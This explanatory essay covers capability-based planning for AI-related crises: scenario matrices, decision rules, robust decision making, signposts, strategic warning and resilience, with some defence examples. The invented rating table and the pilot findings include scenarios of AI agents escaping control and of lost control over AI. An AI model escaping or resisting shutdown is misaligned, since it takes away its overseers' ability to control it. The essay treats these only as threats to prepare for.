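Governments usually prepare for emergencies by ranking threats and concentrating on those at the top. In *capability-based planning*, officials instead ask what the government must be able to do across many scenarios, and then look for gaps. American defence planners have worked this way since the early 2000s. The method suits AI threats because nobody has a reliable ranking of them.

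Even a correct ranking of crises by likelihood can produce a poor plan. Suppose exactly one of five equally damaging crises will happen, with chances of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%. A measure that prevents all the damage from the most likely crisis, but none from the others, prevents 30% of the damage on average. A general measure that prevents half the damage in each of the four most likely crises prevents 45%. If it prevented only a quarter, the average would fall to 22.5% and the specialised measure would be the better choice. The value of a general measure therefore depends on how well it works in each crisis as well as how many crises it covers.

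### Britain's influenza plan and America's fifteen scenarios

An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020 (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, 2026). Officials were right to expect a pandemic, but their plans did not allow for a virus that people could spread without symptoms. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report* found that nobody had properly tested it. When COVID-19 arrived, the government neither applied nor adapted the strategy, and eventually abandoned it.

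Baroness Hallett, who chaired the UK's COVID-19 inquiry, said that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" (Ireland, *UK Government 'failed citizens' with lack of preparation for COVID-19 pandemic*, 2024). The inquiry also found that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable (The National, *Covid UK prepared for the wrong pandemic*, 2024). Coronaviruses had already caused the SARS outbreak of 2003 and the first MERS cases in 2012. Even without guessing the right virus, officials could have asked whether they could quickly test and isolate very large numbers of people in any pandemic. They would have found that they had no system for doing it.

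The United States tried to plan for a wider range of emergencies after the attacks of 2001. *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists 15 national planning scenarios written by the White House's Homeland Security Council. Twelve were terrorist attacks, and the other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. The council left out industrial accidents and floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, partly because it thought responders already knew how to deal with them. Some state and local officials questioned whether the scenarios were plausible and why so many concerned terrorism. The Department of Homeland Security replied that it had not ranked the scenarios by risk because they were meant to test the full range of responses.

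The department drew up more than 1,600 tasks from the scenarios, picked out about 300 critical ones and grouped these into 36 capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the focus on terrorism skewed the result. GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities were useful in all kinds of disaster, which partly contradicts them. For example, rescuers search a collapsed building in much the same way after a bomb or an earthquake. The bias was clearer in prevention, where every capability concerned terrorism, and in spending. Over four years the department gave state and local governments $11.3 billion, primarily to prepare for terrorist attacks. The scenarios were not the only cause, because Congress and the president had told the department to emphasise terrorism.

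Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans the month after GAO completed its report. The country was not ready for it, even though a major hurricane was one of the 15 scenarios.

### A matrix of AI crises and responses

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues applied capability-based planning to AI. They chose four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-related biological threats and AI-related cyber threats. For each class they set three *axes*, which are questions with two possible answers. The axes for cyber incidents are whether anyone intended the harm, whether few or many people have access to the AI capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The answers combine in eight ways, and the team sought a scenario for each combination. This keeps the collection from filling with variants of one familiar disaster. Four classes of eight would make 32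 scenarios, although the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

The team then listed 65 capabilities, each made up of an action and a target, such as containing AI systems that are already in use. For every capability in every scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions, or *gates*:

- Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time, without special preparation?
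- Would the response fail without it, because there is no realistic substitute?

The rater also scores how effective the capability would be and how much its use would harm others, each from 1 to 3. Each scenario has a severity from 1 (a national emergency) to 3 (an existential catastrophe).

A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability counts in a scenario if there is a need for it, its effectiveness is at least 2 and its side effects are no worse than 2. Under the "worst-case" rule, a capability counts only if the scenario has a severity of 3, the capability has no substitute and its effectiveness is at least 2. This rule ignores side effects.

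The ratings in this table are invented. Each cell shows whether the capability is indispensable, then its scores for effectiveness and side effects.

| Capability | Cyberattack on the grid (severity 1) | Engineered virus (severity 2) | Coup using AI (severity 1) | Escaped AI agents (severity 3) | No-regret | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate departments and allies | No, 2, 1 | No, 2, 1 | No, 2, 1 | No, 2, 1 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
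| Run essential services by hand | Yes, 3, 1 | Not needed | No, 1, 1 | No, 2, 1 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Shut down AI systems in use | No, 2, 2 | Not needed | No, 2, 3 | Yes, 3, 3 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

A government that could fund only one capability would choose coordination under the no-regret rule and the shutdown capability under the worst-case rule. The shutdown fails the no-regret rule because using it against escaped AI agents would do severe harm, perhaps by switching off systems that hospitals rely on. The worst-case result depends on a single judgement, because coordination would tie with the shutdown if the raters decided that it had no substitute once AI agents had escaped.

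### What the pilot found

In the pilot, two coordination capabilities, mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under most of the rules. If that result holds with more ratings, a government could start building them before its officials agree on how much risk to accept. For example, it could name a lead agency for each kind of crisis, which takes few resources.

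The order changed when Mengesha and colleagues counted only decisive measures, those with the top effectiveness score and tolerable side effects. Containing AI systems already in use then came first, passing in nine of the 28 scenarios (32%), while mobilising institutions passed in only one (4%). Containment rose in rank as the broadly useful capabilities dropped out. The paper describes its share as rising, but the share cannot be higher than under the no-regret rule, because any capability that passes the decisive test also passes the no-regret one.

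The raters thought a government would need to prepare in advance 12 of the 13 capabilities they assessed. Improvising looked hardest in scenarios where people lost control of AI. In some of those scenarios, 12 capabilities were indispensable, so a government with 11 of them might still fail. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, there would be a 28% chance that all of them worked. For such scenarios, a government may therefore need a small, well-rehearsed core of capabilities more than a long list of them.

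These results illustrate the method and are weak evidence about what to buy. The team did the rating itself and covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. A full matrix of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios has 1,820 cells, each with up to five judgements, and would need several raters per cell. The team tried using language models as raters but says they would first need checking against experts. It also rated what an imagined competent government could do, so each country would still have to find out what its own agencies can do.

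### Adding war between states

The four classes don't include war between states, so a defence ministry would have to add it as a fifth. Its axes could be whether the escalation is intended, whether both sides have nuclear weapons, and whether leaders have minutes or weeks to decide. One of the eight combinations would be a false missile warning between nuclear powers, and another would be a planned attack on a non-nuclear ally after months of visible preparation.

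The ministry would also need to add military capabilities to the list, such as confirming a warning with independent sensors, commanding forces without AI and reaching a rival's leaders within minutes. It would have to count escalation among the side effects. For example, sending missile submarines to sea protects them from attack, but a rival might take it as preparation for a first strike.

Giving every scenario equal weight makes less sense in war, because an enemy looks for the scenario its opponent handles worst. A ministry ready for seven of the eight combinations might face the eighth. The ministry could ask a separate team to play the enemy, choose the combination in the matrix it is least prepared for and try to exploit it.

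### Finding a plan that fails less badly

*Robust decision making*, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND set out in 2003, helps planners choose between plans. Analysts test a plan under many combinations of assumptions, often with a computer model, and look for the conditions in which it fails. Officials then revise the plan and test it again. A common measure of a plan's performance is *regret*, the difference between its result and the best result any available plan would have achieved in the same future.

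Suppose a ministry has three ways to spend the same money, and the scores show how well each would perform out of 100.

| Plan | AI works as promised | Enemies disrupt AI | AI progress stalls | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly autonomous forces | 100 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Mostly crewed forces | 50 | 70 | 90 | 50 |
| Mixed forces | 80 | 60 | 75 | 20 |

In each of the three futures, the mixed plan does worse than the best plan, but not much worse. Planners can then ask how confident someone would have to be to reject it. If the two bad futures are equally likely, autonomous forces have the highest average score only if the chance that AI works as promised is above 68%, and crewed forces only if it is below about 29%. Officials whose estimates range from 30% to 65% could therefore disagree about AI and still agree on the mixed plan.

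The scores are judgements too, and in a real study they would come from models that may be wrong. Robust decision making also cannot identify futures that planners left out.

### Signposts and if-then commitments

Plans made now will need changing, and planners use *signposts*, which are observable signs chosen in advance, to decide when to change them. An *if-then commitment* adds a promise to respond in a particular way if the sign appears. For example, several AI companies have committed to apply stronger security or delay a model's release if the model shows a certain dangerous ability, so they do not have to predict when that will happen.

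Mengesha and colleagues see two weaknesses in the companies' promises. Thresholds differ between developers, and outsiders cannot reliably check whether a model has crossed one. Competition also puts a company at a disadvantage if it keeps a promise when its rivals do not, and Anthropic's 2026 policy makes any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by its competitors. Governments have commitments to make too, because a law that makes companies report serious incidents achieves little if nobody in government has the authority and skill to act on the report.

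A defence ministry could set a signpost for when AI makes its missile submarines much easier to find, which would threaten the country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Each year the navy could hold 20 trials in which its own trackers use the best available sensors and AI to search for one of its submarines without knowing the route. Suppose the trackers normally succeed in 2% of trials, and the ministry wants to know if that rises to 20%.

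A signpost of three successes in a year will give a false alarm in about 0.7% of normal years and detect the change 79% of the time. Lowering the threshold to two raises false alarms to 6% of normal years, or about one in 17, but raises the chance of detection to 93%. Two is the better threshold because missing the change could leave the country without its deterrent, while a false alarm would mean some disrupted patrols and an unneeded batch of decoys.

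The "then" might be that within two weeks of the second success, the head of the navy changes patrol areas and departure times, and within 90 days the ministry orders decoys under a contract it has already signed. The ministry should agree the money and legal authority beforehand. It should also keep the results secret, because a rival would like to know them.

This signpost could still come too late, because a rival's trackers may be ahead of the navy's own and a new class of submarine takes more than a decade to build. For preparations that slow, the ministry needs an earlier sign, such as laboratory progress in combining data from many cheap sensors, or it has to start preparing without one.

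### AI as a source of warning

AI could also help governments notice a coming crisis. *Strategic warning* means alerting leaders early enough for them to prevent an attack or other shock, or to prepare for it. In *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, a joint report by the Special Competitive Studies Project and the Alan Turing Institute, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) found no AI system that could consistently and accurately predict geopolitical crises. They thought AI was most promising for tracking signs of conflict across much more data than people can read, and for setting out possible consequences immediately after a shock. The second use could be particularly valuable for regions that usually get little attention from intelligence agencies.

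AI has improved greatly since April 2025, but two obstacles to predicting crises do not depend only on how capable the models are. Wars and coups are rare, and researchers have recorded them inconsistently, so models have little good data to learn from. Crises also depend on individuals who may act on impulse. In December 2010 a Tunisian fruit seller set himself on fire, and the protests that followed spread across the Arab world. Better records of unemployment and corruption might have shown that Tunisia was unstable, but they could not have shown when the protests would start.

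Balakrishnan and colleagues describe reported successes, including a commercial system's prediction of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. American intelligence agencies publicly predicted that invasion too, and one correct warning is weak evidence of a system's accuracy without a count of its false ones. Even that count can mislead, because a warning will look false if it leads a government to reinforce an ally and the enemy then calls off its attack.

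Under one proposal, Britain and the United States would first agree on shared data standards, then give analysts several models whose results they can compare, and only later build a single simulation of how conflicts start. Starting with the data is sensible, since better records would be useful even if the simulation never worked. The simulation would run thousands of times to show different routes to war, but every run would depend on the designers' assumptions.

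### When AI writes the scenarios

AI-written scenarios may also distort leaders' judgement in a crisis, a danger called *synthetic foresight*. A language model can produce detailed, vivid accounts of what an enemy might do next and attach a probability to each. Leaders may then mistake these possibilities for forecasts.

Reading about an unlikely disaster repeatedly can make it seem normal. If a language model writes 1,000 stories about a blockade of Taiwan and 300 end in nuclear war, that 30% isn't the probability that a real blockade would lead to nuclear war. The figure might come from the prompt, or from training texts that cover wars more than crises that ended quietly.

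A model may also make an ambiguous act look like proof of hostility. In June 2025 Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar in retaliation for American strikes. The attack caused no casualties, and analysts read it as a signal of restraint. Software that sorted events into "hostile" and "peaceful" could have recorded the attack only as hostile.

The effects could become worse if both sides use such systems. Suppose one country's software predicts an attack and its leaders disperse their bombers. The rival's software classifies the dispersal as preparation for war and recommends an alert. The first system then treats the alert as confirmation of its prediction, even though that prediction helped cause the alert.

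No real crisis has followed this pattern. The argument draws on research into automation bias, past intelligence failures and fictional cases. AI could have the opposite effect. In a Taiwan crisis game that the Carnegie Endowment hosted in 2024, leaders delayed their decisions while they examined the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations. Such a delay could prevent a mistaken attack, or leave forces exposed if the enemy is really attacking. AI might also suggest peaceful explanations that frightened advisers had overlooked.

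A ministry could reduce the danger by requiring every set of AI-written scenarios to include innocent explanations and ways out of the crisis, and by removing percentages not backed by a record of accuracy. It could test the rule by giving one group of officers vivid AI scenarios and another group the same facts in plain text, then comparing how likely each group thought an attack was.

### Resilience and its cost

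Some preparations work even if planners can't forecast a crisis or identify who caused it. Jackson argues for resilience on the assumption that AI accidents will become routine, and recommends that operators of power and communication systems keep a way to run them without AI. Companies can limit how many actions an AI agent may take in an hour. A data centre can prepare to disconnect one customer's dangerous system without shutting down everyone else's. These measures would have helped in RAND's exercise about an attack by AI agents, no matter who was responsible.

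The Alexander Hamilton Society's *Driving in the Dark* outlines a similar argument by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, that defence strategy should work even when its predictions fail. Equipment that engineers can adapt quickly is more valuable when nobody knows how it will be used.

Jackson argues that resilience can pay for itself, even in competition with a country that adopts advanced AI first, although spare crews and manual controls look wasteful in years without a failure. If AI brings the leader benefits of 100 a year, while accidents and disruption cost it 95, the leader gains 5 a year. A second country that starts five years later with the same benefits but 5% lower costs gains 9.75 a year, so its total gain overtakes the leader's a little over ten years after the leader started.

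That result depends on accidents being expensive. If they cost the leader only 20 a year, the latecomer would need about 405 years to catch up. If resilience cost more than 4.75 a year, the advantage in the first case would disappear. Jackson's argument is therefore strongest for measures that are cheap or that also help in ordinary emergencies, such as good cybersecurity and disease surveillance. He sets extreme catastrophes aside, so his argument does not show how much to spend on preventing them.

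A company has less reason to pay for backups when it may still lose power or data because its suppliers didn't pay for theirs. Governments may have to set minimum standards for the systems everyone depends on.

### Too many scenarios and hidden probabilities

Each extra axis doubles the number of scenarios. If Mengesha and colleagues had applied all six of their axes to every class, they would have produced 64 scenarios per class and 256 in total. A committee cannot work through that many, but analysts can search the full set by computer and show leaders only the few in which the present plan fails, along with the assumption that makes it fail.

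A harder objection is that planners who refuse to estimate probabilities end up using them anyway. If every scenario counts equally, the choice of scenarios determines the result. In the American set, a capability useful only against terrorism would have passed in 12 of the 15 scenarios, and one useful only in natural disasters would have passed in three. Counting scenarios would have had the same effect as assuming that terrorism was four times as likely as natural disasters, which nobody had claimed. Officials also judge likelihood whenever they reject a scenario as implausible.

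Mengesha and colleagues accept that leaving scenarios unweighted is not neutral. Planners can at least check how much the weights matter. In the invented matrix, coordination passes the no-regret rule in all four scenarios, so no set of weights could move it from first place. Running services by hand passes in two, and its value depends heavily on how likely a cyberattack is. The ministry would need to debate probabilities only for capabilities like this one.

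### Why leaders ignore foresight

The Pentagon has more experience with planning scenarios than almost any other organisation, and much of it is discouraging. Michael Fitzsimmons, a defence analyst who had worked on such scenarios, examined the record in *Scenario Planning and Strategy in the Pentagon* (2019), a study for the U.S. Army War College. In 2002 the department set up a joint process for developing scenarios because each armed service was using its own and planning relied too much on two possible wars, against Iraq and North Korea. Over the next decade staff produced dozens of new scenarios, with detailed data on the forces each would need.

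The best test of the process came in 2011, when President Obama asked for a further $400 billion in savings over ten years. The department had to decide which missions it could still afford, the kind of question the scenarios were meant to answer. But the Joint Staff and the Pentagon's cost-assessment office, which had both helped run the process, based their analyses on current operations and existing war plans. Defense Secretary Leon Panetta's planning guidance left the scenarios out. A later working group used them a little, alongside conflicts that senior leaders had suggested. Fitzsimmons concludes that the scenarios had little influence on the resulting strategy or budget.

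He blames a mismatch between the scenarios and their users. Staff who design equipment need a few very detailed scenarios, and the process served them fairly well. But a defence secretary choosing between a larger navy and a larger army needs to compare many futures quickly. The secretary also spends most days on current operations, which leaves little attention for a hypothetical war ten years away.

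The search for agreement made the scenarios even less useful. If the army and the marines both wanted a mission, planners might split it between them. They might leave out swarming drones, even if they seemed promising, because official doctrine did not yet cover them. Such a process would probably handle AI badly, since existing doctrine does not describe the most important possibilities.

Fitzsimmons based his account on his own experience, documents and interviews with more than a dozen officials. It covers one country's process, and some of its evidence is weak. He notes, for instance, that three defence secretaries never mentioned the process in their memoirs, but memoirs leave out most office procedures. He also credits the scenarios with helping to shape the force plans in the 2010 defence review.

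Better analysis alone may not solve the problem. Fitzsimmons cites a comparison of Robert McNamara, who brought centralised, formal analysis to the Pentagon in the 1960s, with Melvin Laird, who managed it very differently a few years later. The two had similarly limited influence over weapons programmes. Each man's influence on a particular decision depended on how much effort he personally put into it.

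The Strategist's *Wildcard scenarios* (2026), an article from an Australian defence institute, makes the related complaint that planners had surely considered a new land war in Europe before 2022, but defence reviews did not fund an adequate response. It argues that scenarios are not at fault if leaders fail to act on them. That is fair, but a ministry that paid for the scenarios still gets no benefit from them when this happens.

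The Strategist suggests asking leaders what they would regret not having done across several extreme scenarios, which gives them a decision to make. Fitzsimmons would separate quick, broad exercises for leaders from the detailed work that equipment planners need. Before each exercise, a ministry could combine the two ideas by naming the budget line or order that the result might change and the official who can change it. If nobody can name these, the staff could spend the time on practical preparations, such as testing backup generators.
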